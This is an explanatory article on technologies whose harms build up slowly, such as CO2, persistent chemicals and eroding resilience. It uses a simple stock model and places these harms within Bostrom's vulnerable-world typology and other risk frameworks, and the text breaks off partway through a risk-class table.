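# Technologies whose harms accumulate gradually: how slow-acting dangers are classified and compared

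## What makes a technology's harm slow-acting?

Slow-acting harm from a technology builds up over years or decades of ordinary use. Nuclear weapons, the usual example of a dangerous invention, can instead flatten a city within moments, and the cause is obvious. Carbon dioxide (CO2) from coal, oil and gas does its damage by collecting in the air. The warming is an unintended effect of burning fuel, and no single car journey makes a measurable difference. Yet CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency, projects a CO2 concentration of 427.7 parts per million for 2026, 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level.

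The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two thought experiments in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In one, anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In the other, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. Bostrom puts the two cases in different classes of technological vulnerability because the easy bombs lead to ruin through a few people with murderous or reckless motives, whereas the warming results from a great many people burning fuel for everyday reasons.

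"Slow-acting vulnerability" is a working term, not an established category, for a state of technology in which continued ordinary use leads by default to catastrophic harm that builds up over years or decades. "By default" means unless people take unusual steps to prevent it. "Catastrophic" excludes the gradual wear and nuisance that every technology causes.

People who work on disasters use "vulnerability" more narrowly. They separate a hazard, which is an event or process that can do damage, from a vulnerability, which is a condition that leaves people open to it. PreventionWeb's glossary, *Disasters from A to Z*, gives the UN's 2017 definition, under which a disaster happens when hazardous events meet conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity. A storm that kills hundreds in a town of flimsy houses may only break windows in a town of solid ones. Bostrom's vulnerability belongs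 to a whole civilization at a certain level of technology. It begins when a dangerous capability arrives and ends when people gain an affordable protection or lose the capability. The working term follows his usage. With fossil fuels, CO2 is the hazard. The vulnerability, if there is one, is the condition of a world that can burn coal cheaply, where billions of people have reasons to do so and no authority can reliably stop them.

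### Stocks, delays and lock-in

A stock is the amount of something that has built up, and a flow is the amount that enters or leaves in a year. The water in a bath is a stock, and the water coming in from the tap and going out through the drain are flows. Turning the tap down lowers the water level only if less water then comes in than goes out.

The CO2 figures for 2026 show that a flow, yearly fossil emissions, can fall while the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere keeps rising. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reported a projected 0.4 per cent fall in fossil emissions to 38.2 billion tonnes, the first yearly fall since 2020. But emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use rose enough to lift the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, and the atmospheric concentration rose by a projected 2.2 parts per million. Land and ocean have taken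 up 49 per cent of human emissions over the past decade, according to CSIRO, so emissions would have to fall by roughly half before the concentration stopped rising, and further if the uptake weakened.

Latency is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of its harm. Asbestos is the standard example, because its fibres can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes them in. Latency is independent of accumulation. A substance can build up for years and cause harm promptly once there is enough of it, or it can pass through the body quickly and leave an injury that appears much later.

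Lasting stocks and past exposures both produce committed harm, which is harm that will still occur after the activity causing it has stopped. A stock keeps causing harm until it decays, and illnesses caused by past exposure will still appear.

Lock-in occurs when the investment, habits and institutions built around a technology make it hard to abandon, which delays the end of its use. A city that has spent fifty years laying out suburbs for the car cannot give up petrol in the year it learns of a reason to. A technology can also do slow harm by weakening resilience, the capacity of a society or system to absorb a shock and recover, even if it causes no poisoning or warming.

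### Four patterns behind the word "slow"

The UN's disaster vocabulary defines a slow-onset disaster as one that emerges gradually over time. The General Assembly adopted the vocabulary in February 2017, according to UNDRR's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*. ODM's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, a copy of the vocabulary on the website of Dominica's government, gives drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples. An epidemic can spread through a country in weeks, while the sea takes centuries to rise, so "slow" here means little more than slower than a sudden disaster such as an earthquake.

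Crisis researchers have refined the idea by timing the end of a crisis separately from its start. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) reproduces a scheme with four types. A "fast-burning" crisis starts and ends fast, while a "long-shadow" crisis starts fast but ends slowly. A "cathartic" crisis starts slowly and ends fast, and a "slow-burning" or creeping crisis starts and ends slowly. By this scheme, even a bomb can do some of its harm slowly. Bostrom recounts that after the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom the blast had touched.

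The scheme sorts crises by their timing but does not specify what drives the slow phase. At least four different processes can be at work.

The simplest kind of slow-acting harm comes from a stock that builds up over time. Each time a kettle boils, it gains a film of limescale too thin to see, and after a year or two the element is slow to heat. The harm grows roughly in step with the deposit, and anyone can track it by looking inside. CO2 in the air and persistent chemicals in soil are stocks of this kind.

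An effect can be delayed even when nothing harmful is building up. Someone who burns in the sun every summer as a teenager may develop skin cancer at fifty. Today's cases of such an illness result from exposure decades ago, so case counts can look reassuring while the exposure that will cause the next wave is at its peak.

Sometimes harm stays small for a long time, then rises abruptly once a threshold is crossed. Snow can build up on a flat roof all winter with no effect on the rooms below until the beams give way. Bostrom imagines a climate in which greenhouse gases gradually build up with little observable effect and temperatures then shoot up. In such cases the stock of snow or gas grows, but the damage does not keep pace with it, so watching the damage gives no warning.

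Erosion of resilience also ends suddenly, but it takes an outside shock to cause the failure, whereas the snow-laden roof falls under its own load. A family spends slightly more than it earns and makes up the difference from savings. Nothing goes wrong for years. Then the car breaks down, and the family misses the rent because of a repair bill it could once have paid easily. The breakdown is quite an ordinary shock, but an onlooker would probably blame the missed rent on it rather than on the years of overspending.

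Boin and colleagues describe a similar process in public institutions. When a long-foreseen problem becomes a crisis, officials can hardly claim that nobody saw it coming, and they lose trust as they struggle to defend themselves. Boin and colleagues call this a "slow drip" loss of legitimacy, which weakens the capacity to deal with later problems.

Most real technologies mix these processes, but the distinction matters because each process calls for a different response. Stopping the snowfall a day before the beams give way prevents all the damage. Giving up sunbathing at forty does not undo burns from twenty-five years earlier. The family could not have prevented the breakdown, so its remedy was to rebuild its savings.

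### A stock model

Simple arithmetic captures the growing stock well enough to show why persistence matters so much. Let E be the amount a technology adds each year, and d the share of the existing stock that decay or removal takes away each year. Then:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − d) + E

The stock grows as long as E, the amount added each year, exceeds the amount removed, which is d times the stock. Removal increases with the stock, so the stock eventually levels off at E/d. Starting from zero, the stock after n years is (E/d) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ).

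Suppose people add 10 units each of two substances every year (E = 10) for fifty years and then stop, and that harm begins once the stock of either passes 300 units. One substance is persistent, and 1 per cent of it disappears each year (d = 0.01). The other is short-lived, and 20 per cent of it disappears each year (d = 0.2). Any given amount of the persistent substance takes 69 years to fall by half, compared with about three years for the short-lived one.

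| Year | Stock with d = 0.01 | Stock with d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 45 |
| 20 | 182 | 49 |
| 36 | 304 | 50 |
| 50 (additions stop) | 395 | 50 |
| 60 | 357 | 5 |
| 77 | 301 | under 1 |
| 78 | 298 | under 1 |
| 100 | 239 | under 1 |

The short-lived substance levels off at 50 and never comes near the threshold, however long people use it. The persistent one passes 300 in year 36 and continues to rise toward 1,000. Yearly use is the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from d.

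Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, found the same contrast in a fuller simulation. They modelled hypothetical chemicals moving between the world's air, surface ocean and soil, all released at the same constant rate. Chemicals with a half-life of 2 days reached their final level in 20 days. Those with a half-life of 2,000 days, about five and a half years, took between 33 and 48.5 years, and their final level was more than 500 times as high. The factor is less than 1,000, the ratio of the half-lives, because some of the long-lived material moves into the stratosphere, deep ocean or deep soil without being destroyed.

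Persistence also affects how strongly a clean record supports the conclusion that a substance is safe. Imagine an inspector who examines both substances in year 20 and finds no harm from either. This is good evidence for the short-lived substance, because its stock is already at 49 out of a possible 50 and will hardly grow at the present rate of use. It is almost no evidence for the persistent one, since its stock is less than a fifth of the level it will eventually reach.

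In practice, detection has often come late. Manufacturers began producing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily compounds used in electrical equipment, in 1929. According to Cousins and colleagues, scientists first reported PCBs in the environment in the late 1960s, nearly forty years later.

Stopping late prolongs the harm long after additions end. In the example, people give up the persistent substance in year 50, fourteen years after the stock crossed the threshold of 300, and the stock then takes a little over 27 years to fall back below it. About two thirds of the time above the threshold therefore comes after the last addition, and all the harm in that period is committed harm. If people had stopped in year 36, the stock would have fallen back below the threshold within two years. Each year of delay adds very roughly two years to this decline. Latency can delay the stop further. If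 the harm took twenty years to show after the crossing, so that people stopped in year 56, the stock would have reached 430 and would need about 36 years to fall back below 300.

The same arithmetic can show the effect of lock-in. Suppose people notice the problem at once, in year 36, but need twenty years to stop using the substance, cutting additions by half a unit each year. The stock keeps rising until year 49, by which time they have cut additions by 65 per cent, and it falls below 300 only in about year 67. Anyone who judged the policy by the stock would think it was failing for the first thirteen years.

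The chemical simulation shows a similar overshoot. Cousins and colleagues simulated emissions that rose for ten years and then fell for ten. The level of the short-lived chemical rose and fell with emissions. The long-lived one kept rising for four and a half years after emissions peaked and lingered long after they ended. The researchers compare this to perfluoroalkyl acids, extremely stable compounds in the group known as PFASs. Efforts to cut emissions of these acids began around 2000. Levels of one of them, PFOS, then started to fall in human blood, but by 2019 there was no evidence of a consistent decline of any of them in the environment or in wildlife.

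A substance with a high d can also cross a threshold if people emit enough of it. If they add 100 units a year of the short-lived substance instead of 10, its stock rises toward 500 and passes 300 in year 5. The harm then appears early, while people still remember the substance's introduction, and once they stop adding it, the stock falls below 300 within three years, even from the full 500. Cousins and colleagues object to calling such heavily used chemicals "pseudo-persistent" because their high levels come entirely from high emissions and a ban clears them quickly. By contrast, if a persistent chemical has a half-life of five years, a quarter of what is in the environment today will still be there in ten years, whatever regulators decide in the meantime.

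### What the model leaves out

The threshold of 300 is an assumption and does not affect the rest of the arithmetic. Real harm may rise smoothly from the first unit, or jump at a level that nobody knows until the stock has passed it. A user who assumes the wrong threshold can therefore calculate the stock correctly and still misjudge the danger. Cousins and colleagues stress that scientists cannot list every possible effect of a chemical in advance, so an unexpected one can appear at a concentration thought harmless.

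The model also holds the removal rate, d, fixed, which rules out the feedback that occurs with CO2. According to research described in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025), warming and its effects left the land and ocean sinks about 15 per cent weaker over the past decade than they would otherwise have been. The decline of the sinks accounts for about 8 per cent of the rise in CO2 since 1960. The growing stock lowers d, which makes the stock grow faster, so a forecast with a constant d would underestimate its growth.

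Like d, E is not constant. Production of the perfluoroalkyl acids rose continually from 1950 to 2000, so their levels never settled. People also react to what they see, sometimes unhelpfully. Boin and colleagues point out that when authorities deal effectively with an early symptom, attention may drift away and the underlying threat can grow again unnoticed. An effective response to a symptom in year 20 might therefore delay serious action on the threat itself.

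The most awkward omission is harm with no measurable stock. CO2 can be measured in parts per million or tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for a society's trust in its institutions or its capacity to recover from a shock, and no way to measure how much of either was lost last year. One can still say that trust or resilience is declining, and survey answers or response times may give a rough idea of the direction. But nobody can fill in E, d or the threshold, so the equation cannot show whether the danger point is forty years off or already past.

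## Where do slow harms fit in Bostrom's types of technological vulnerability?

Bostrom's typology classifies a dangerous technology by who uses it and why, so it doesn't require the numbers for trust or resilience that the stock model needs and nobody has. He puts his example of extreme warming in Type 2b, but the typology has no class for slow harms in general, and some of them belong under other types.

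### The urn and the vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

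The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable means of solving global coordination problems or protecting global commons such as the atmosphere. Motives also vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, while a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

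Civilizational devastation means a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade. Today 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of the population is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify dangers bad enough to justify drastic remedies, such as intense surveillance or a much stronger world authority. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

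### Who acts, and why

The four types have the following conditions:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): at some level of technology, powerful actors can cause civilization-devastating harm and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so.
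- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): at some level of technology, in the semi-anarchic default condition, a great many actors have incentives to take some slightly damaging action, and the combined effect is devastation.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): some technology carries a hidden risk, so that the default outcome when people discover the technology is inadvertent devastation.

Type 1 depends on rare motives. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but if millions of people could do it, a few would. Both kinds of Type 2 depend on motives that most people share. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of those who could drive a car chose to. Type 2a also requires a single actor able to do enough damage to devastate civilization, while Type 2b does not. As an example of Type 2a, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track. Neither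 superpower can count on being able to strike back, so each is tempted to shoot first out of fear of the other.

In the Type 0 scenario, a physics experiment unexpectedly produces "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical form of matter, which convert the whole planet into more of that matter. Bostrom uses "inadvertent" in a strict sense: the disaster must come from bad luck, not from a failure to coordinate. Even if the key actors were adequately coordinated, they would go ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

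### The "worse global warming" thought experiment

Bostrom starts from the real climate, taking 3 to 4.5 degrees of warming by 2100 as a typical forecast if nobody does much to cut emissions. Besides the far more sensitive climate, he imagines fossil fuels being more abundant and cheaper to extract, so that people burn more of them. He also imagines clean energy being more expensive and harder to develop, and warming setting off stronger feedbacks.

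These changes affect different parts of the stock model. Cheaper coal raises E, the amount people add each year. Costlier alternatives strengthen lock-in. In a more sensitive climate, each tonne of CO2 does more harm, so the danger begins at a lower concentration, although the sensitivity does not directly affect the size of the stock.

In the two-phase version, greenhouse gases build up with little noticeable effect before temperatures jump. Until then, a country that burns coal freely has much the same weather as one that has given it up at great expense, so voters in both can judge the danger only from scientists' predictions. Bostrom adds that for the jump to threaten civilization as a whole, we may also have to assume that geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, is infeasible. Otherwise people might be able to cool the planet once the jump began.

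In an endnote, Bostrom points out a problem with the hypothetical of a very sensitive climate. The air held about 4,000 parts per million of CO2 in the Cambrian period, around 500 million years ago, compared with about 410 when he was writing. If the climate had been that sensitive, past CO2 levels would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life, and human civilization would probably not exist. Bostrom therefore suggests a case closer to reality, involving a compound that industry produces but that hardly occurs in nature. His example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which countries phased out under the Montreal Protocol because they destroy the ozone layer. CFCs are also very potent greenhouse gases per kilogram. In the counterfactual, industry finds them useful on a far greater scale than it really did, and they have "dramatic delayed cumulative effects on global climate".

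This is the closest Bostrom comes to describing a slow-acting vulnerability, since it combines a growing stock with latency. It also shows why a synthetic substance can be harder to judge than CO2. Hundreds of millions of years of natural history limit how dangerous CO2 could turn out to be, but we have no such record for a compound that chemists first made a few decades ago.

### Fast and slow cases of every type

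None of the four definitions specifies how much time passes between an action and its harm. The "combined effect" in the definition of Type 2b is the total effect of many actors, who could act over a century or all in the same hour. Type 2b seems slow because its main example is slow. If speed plays no part in the typology, it should be possible to construct slow cases of Type 0 and Type 2a and a fast case of Type 2b.

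For a slow Type 0, suppose that food companies adopt a new preservative that passes every known safety test and greatly reduces waste. Forty years after people first eat it, it causes a fatal brain disease, and by then most of the world's population has eaten it. A perfectly coordinated world would have approved it too, given what anyone knew, so the disaster is bad luck in Bostrom's sense. His definition sets no deadline for the harm, though it describes the outcome "when it is discovered", which may suggest immediate ruin. His explanation of the definition depends on what the actors believed and whether they could coordinate.

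As an example of a slow Type 2a vulnerability, suppose three rival powers fly high-altitude military aircraft whose exhaust destroys ozone. Any one fleet, flown for thirty years, would ruin harvests worldwide. All three governments know this, but none will ground its aircraft while the others keep flying. Bostrom mentions a special case of Type 2a in which a set of regimes together reach the threshold by harming their own populations to keep power or gain resources. This case might also be slow, since he gives no timescale and decades of deliberate neglect could kill as many people as a massacre.

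A fast Type 2b vulnerability needs many people to act at once. Suppose a cheap device switches on household appliances when electricity is cheapest. Each home saves a little money and puts a tiny extra strain on the grid. One evening a billion homes switch on in the same second, and the surge destroys transformers that will take many years to replace. Bostrom's "runaway mob" scenario, which he treats as Type 2b, could also be quick. A mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, so people join to save their lives and the mob keeps growing.

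Even Type 1 has a slow version, since a fanatic could release a virus that causes no symptoms for twenty years. In the table, the names in quotation marks are Bostrom's and the other cases are invented.

| Type | Who acts, and why | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people who are willing to destroy civilization | "Easy nukes" | A virus with a latency of twenty years |
| 2a | Powerful actors with strong incentives | "Safe first strike" | Military fleets that destroy ozone |
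| 2b | A great many actors with everyday incentives | A surge from household devices | "Worse global warming" |
| 0 | Responsible actors who misjudge a hidden risk | "Surprising strangelets" | A preservative with a latency of forty years |

In a slow-acting vulnerability, continued ordinary use of a technology does the harm. This definition includes the slow cases of Type 2b and Type 0. It excludes the virus, because releasing it is not ordinary use. The military fleets are a borderline case, since routine flights do the damage but only three governments are responsible.

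When harm builds up slowly, it can be hard to tell Type 2a from Type 2b. A large country's emissions come from millions of drivers and households, who fit the definition of Type 2b, but its government decides whether to tax petrol or build coal plants. If the climate were so sensitive that one large country's emissions could devastate civilization, that government would fit the definition of Type 2a. The classification would then depend on whether the citizens or the state counted as the actor.

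### How one technology can change type

Whether a vulnerability is Type 0 depends on what coordinated people would decide, and new knowledge can change their decision. Bostrom makes a related point with a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", named after the Castle Bravo test. In that test, physicists overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope, and a bomb meant to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15. In Bostrom's scenario, physicists just as easily overlook that a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, and the first nuclear test ends all life on Earth.

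Bostrom says that a variant of this apparent accident fits Type 2a, because the actors' strategic situation pushes them into a risk that none of them wants. Suppose that calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

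The same reasoning suggests that a technology with a slow harm can pass from Type 0 to Type 2b, although this is an inference from Bostrom's definitions and he does not make the claim himself. In the preservative example, while nobody knows of the disease, coordinated governments would approve the product because they expect it to do more good than harm, which makes it a Type 0 case. Once researchers discover the disease, coordinated governments would ban the preservative, but each company and each country still gains by using it, perhaps because its food exports would otherwise spoil. If use continues for that reason, the failure is one of coordination and the case has become Type 2b, even though the preservative's chemistry has not changed.

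Bostrom's CFC example would probably have changed type in the same way. He presents it as a variant of "worse global warming", which is Type 2b, but it would have begun as Type 0 if the delayed effects had come as a surprise. Discovering the harm can also end the vulnerability, if a cheap substitute exists and people switch to it before much damage is done.

The persistent substance from the stock model, which does harm above 300 units, can be used to separate the effects of bad luck and poor coordination. Suppose that scientists discover the danger in year 36, when the stock is 304, but people carry on as before until year 50, when it is 395. About 264 of those units are left from the years before the discovery, and 131 come from the fourteen years after it. Two thirds of the stock is therefore due to bad luck, but without the third due to poor coordination, the stock would be well below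 300 and would do no harm in year 50. If scientists had discovered the danger only in year 50, the stock would have stayed above the threshold for another 27 years even with perfect coordination from then on, unless someone had found a way to remove the substance.

Speed therefore matters in practice, even though it does not define the types. A strangelet disaster would leave no survivors to learn from it, whereas a slow Type 0 danger may be discovered while the harm is still accumulating. Research that finds the danger early turns an unavoidable accident into a problem that governments can solve if they act. Bostrom notes that risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure.

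Scientific progress can create a danger. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a CO2 atmosphere and widespread sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is essentially unknown there, but once the inhabitants understand the chemistry, anyone could easily start a blaze that would spread through the sands and consume everything in its path. By contrast, ignorance gives no protection against a persistent chemical, because its stock grows whether or not anyone understands it.

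In practice, people learn about a harm gradually, and some learn before others. Evidence might raise the estimated probability of serious harm from 1 per cent to 30 and then to 90 over several decades. Coordinated governments would stop using the technology at some point during that rise, depending on how much they valued its benefits, so nobody could date the change of type exactly. A manufacturer may also learn of the harm years before its customers do and conceal it. The risk is then still hidden from most people, but it would be odd to call the result bad luck. Bostrom discusses a similar conflict of interest in an endnote, where he notes that officials who fund risky physics experiments may care more about satisfying curiosity than the public does. He counts the excessive experimentation that could result as a coordination problem. By that standard, a harm that a manufacturer conceals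 is not purely a case of Type 0.

### Is a gradual decline a "destructive event"?

Bostrom's threshold refers to a "destructive event", and the wars, epidemic and economic slump he compares it with each took a few years. Read narrowly, that term would exclude a decline that took a century. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) criticise this kind of "event-focus" in research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). They say the field has mostly considered discrete events that lead to humanity's end within a relatively short time, and argue that indirect or longer paths can lead to the same outcome and may be more probable.

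A wider reading that includes slow harms fits Bostrom's paper better. He describes the small actions in a Type 2b case as contributing to what "cumulatively becomes a civilization-devastating problem", and 15 degrees of warming could hardly happen in a year. His reason for setting the threshold where he does also applies to slow harms. If 1.2 billion deaths would justify drastic prevention, they would do so whether they took one year or fifty. Bostrom had already described a slow catastrophe in his 2002 taxonomy of existential risks. He wrote that a "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values, might take a relatively long time, but that near-term choices could settle whether it happened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to artificial intelligence (AI) step by step, quotes this taxonomy.

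Even on the wider reading, the threshold is hard to apply to a decline, because the size of the fall in GDP depends on the baseline. If a slow harm held world economic growth to 1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, then after 70 years GDP would be 50 per cent lower than it would have been without the harm, but twice as large as when the harm began. Bostrom does not say which baseline he means, although his comparison with the Great Depression suggests a fall from an earlier level.

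Counting deaths is no easier. 1.2 billion deaths spread over a century come to 12 million a year, and many of the victims might have lived only a few years longer without the harm. Bostrom gives no rule for counting these early deaths. A chemical that halved the birth rate would kill nobody, so it would count as devastating only if GDP fell far enough. Anyone who claims that a slow harm reaches the threshold therefore has to specify a period for counting deaths and a baseline for measuring GDP.

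### Why the remedy is governance more than policing

Bostrom considers four general ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks that halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that forgoing particular technologies can make sense.

Changing people's motives would do little to prevent a Type 2b danger. Bostrom gives the example of an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He thinks it plausible that half the population would take it for a saving of less than 1 per cent. If people became so much more altruistic that half of them would take it only for a saving of at least 2 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, this would prevent disaster only if the actual saving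 was between 1 and 2 per cent.

Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean surveillance close enough for the authorities to stop a forbidden act before it happens. Type 1 vulnerabilities call for it because a single successful act may do unacceptable harm. In the "worse global warming" scenario, dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape punishment. Getting enough states to agree on limits is harder. Even a government with perfect control of its own territory might prefer to let other countries bear the cost of cutting emissions. Bostrom's remedy is a global institution that can compel every state to do its part.

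This argument depends on the slowness of the warming as well as on its type. Fining the owners of the household devices would be useless after the devices had destroyed the grid, so someone would have to control the switching in advance. Bostrom says that a danger like the runaway mob might require much stronger surveillance and social control. So two dangers of the same type can need different remedies because one develops much faster than the other.

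A tax could remove the temptation in Bostrom's example. If an action saves 2 per cent of income but is taxed at 3 per cent of income, nobody gains by it. Nielsen argues that markets undersupply safety because it is largely a public good, and he calls taxes on harmful side effects a classic solution. The rate is hard to set for a slow harm because most of the damage lies in the future. States would also have to agree to levy the tax, or production could move to countries without it.

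Governments have more time to act on a slow harm but less reason to hurry. Bostrom expects strong public support for extreme measures after a few spectacular disasters, but he warns that without such incontrovertible evidence, the will to act may never appear. Treaties can take decades to negotiate. By the time everyone sees a danger clearly, there may be little time left to set up protection, and if people can plausibly deny the danger, it may already be too late. In the case of a persistent substance, the stock would already be bound to pass the danger point by the time everyone agreed that the danger was real.

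Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol as a success against a global problem, but says that efforts against global warming inspire no such confidence. In both cases many actors each did slight damage for ordinary reasons, so a danger's type does not determine whether countries will coordinate against it. He also warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He reaches no overall verdict on whether the protection a world government could provide would be worth that risk.

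### Proposals to extend the typology

No published proposal appears to extend Bostrom's typology with a type defined by speed. The closest is Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), which adds a "fifth possibility" to the four types. In this scenario, the technologies that Bostrom calls white and grey balls accumulate and come to depend on one another until a shock brings down the whole system, even if no black ball is ever drawn.

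Manheim begins with a simple model. If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails with probability Fᵢ, then

probability that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

A system with ten components, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing that year. With a hundred components, the chance is 63 per cent. These figures hold only if components fail independently, but real ones often share a weak point. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their metallic paint suppliers all bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down.

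Large-scale collapse requires three further conditions. First, simpler alternatives must no longer be available, for instance because firms have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have left. Second, failures must be rare enough that, before one occurs, people have time to build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace. Third, a failure must either spread from system to system or hit many of them at once. Firms that invest moderately in reliability help create the second condition, because they prevent small breakdowns. Dependence then deepens, and the eventual breakdown is larger.

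Manheim also describes developments that would refute the hypothesis. New technologies might favour robustness over efficiency in every critical field, resources might become so abundant that backups cost little, or engineers might learn to find weak points before they fail.

In Manheim's fragile world, fragility builds up over decades, but the collapse can be quick. The scenario requires an accumulation of interdependent technologies, so a single persistent pollutant would not qualify, however slowly it acted. The case may not need a new type under Bostrom's criteria. Each firm underinvests in resilience because it would bear only part of the losses from a wider failure. This is the incentive structure of Type 2b, and Manheim compares it to climate change. Where firms cannot see the fragility they are adding, the case also resembles Type 0. Manheim presents a fragile world as a possible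 subclass of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. Still, the proposal identifies a danger that regulators would miss if they checked inventions one at a time. Manheim argues that policing would not reduce this danger, and recommends explicit investment in technologies that promote resilience.

Liu and colleagues offer a different classification, which they first presented in 2016, before Bostrom's paper appeared. They treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. They sort vulnerabilities and exposures by origin: human nature or humanity's place in the universe, failure to act, misguided action, or deliberate design. They are mainly concerned with long, indirect paths to disaster, but duration is not one of their categories.

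Some writers on AI divide catastrophes partly by pace. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, caused by an abrupt event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also separates gradual scenarios from a sudden AI takeover. Both concern only AI, and neither adds a type to Bostrom's four.

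A general "slow" type would overlap with the existing ones. "Worse global warming" would also belong to Type 2b, and the preservative would also belong to Type 0. It would be simpler to keep the four types and record, for each danger, how long the harm takes to appear and whether anyone yet knows about it.

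## How do other risk frameworks classify delayed and accumulating harm?

In 1998, 21 years before Bostrom's paper on vulnerable worlds, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) published a scheme that records delay for every risk. The WBGU is a panel of scientists that has advised Germany's federal government since 1992. Its report, *World in Transition*, divides global environmental risks into classes and gives strategies for each. Ortwin Renn, a council member, and Andreas Klinke, a research associate, were mainly responsible for the classes. They explained the scheme in English in *Prometheus Unbound* (1999) and published an article on their approach, *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

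Engineers and insurers commonly measure a risk by multiplying its probability by the damage it would do. Suppose a warehouse has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill 1,000 people, while each year's use of a solvent in a factory kills one worker thirty years later. Both risks come to one expected death per year of operation. The warehouse owner can reduce the risk at once by installing sprinklers, but if the factory stops using the solvent after thirty years, thirty workers will still die. Multiplying probability by damage leaves out the delay, and so it also leaves out the committed harm, meaning the deaths that past use will still cause.

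The council kept the formula for ordinary risks but judged it inadequate for the rest. It also argued that people cannot rely on trial and error when an error would have global consequences. The ancient Greeks cut down their forests and ruined much of their soil, but the damage stayed in Greece.

### The eight criteria

Klinke and Renn describe a risk by eight criteria:

- Extent of damage: how much harm the hazard can do.
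- Probability of occurrence: how likely that harm is.
- Incertitude: what remains unknown once analysts have estimated the probabilities, from statistical error to plain ignorance.
- Ubiquity: how widely the damage spreads geographically.
- Persistency: how long the damage lasts.
- Reversibility: whether people can restore the earlier state, for instance by replanting a forest or cleaning water.
- Delay effect: the latency between the initial event and the damage.
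- Potential of mobilization: how much conflict and protest the risk provokes, especially where people think its burdens and benefits are unfairly shared.

Persistency here refers to the damage, whereas persistence in the stock model referred to the substance. The two can differ, since a poison that leaves the body within a day may permanently destroy a nerve. None of the criteria measures accumulation, so two pollutants could receive the same eight scores today even if one has levelled off and the other has reached only a tenth of its final level.

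The council first uses the criteria to place a risk in one of three areas. The German government's report to parliament on the scheme, Bundesregierung (2000), gives household landfills as an example of the "normal" area, where existing law is enough. Special-waste landfills are in the "border" area, which calls for measures to bring the risk down to normal. Nuclear winter is in the "prohibited" area, where the council recommends a ban unless society agrees to accept the risk for the sake of its benefits.

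Eight criteria would allow 256 combinations even if each could only be high or low. Klinke and Renn reduced these to six classes, because some criteria usually go together and other combinations have few or no real examples. Each class has a name from Greek myth and contains risks that reach an extreme on one or more criteria.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Other extreme | Example | Main strategy |
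|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low | High | None needed | Nuclear power plants | Reduce the potential for disaster |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | None needed | Earthquakes | Find out the probability |
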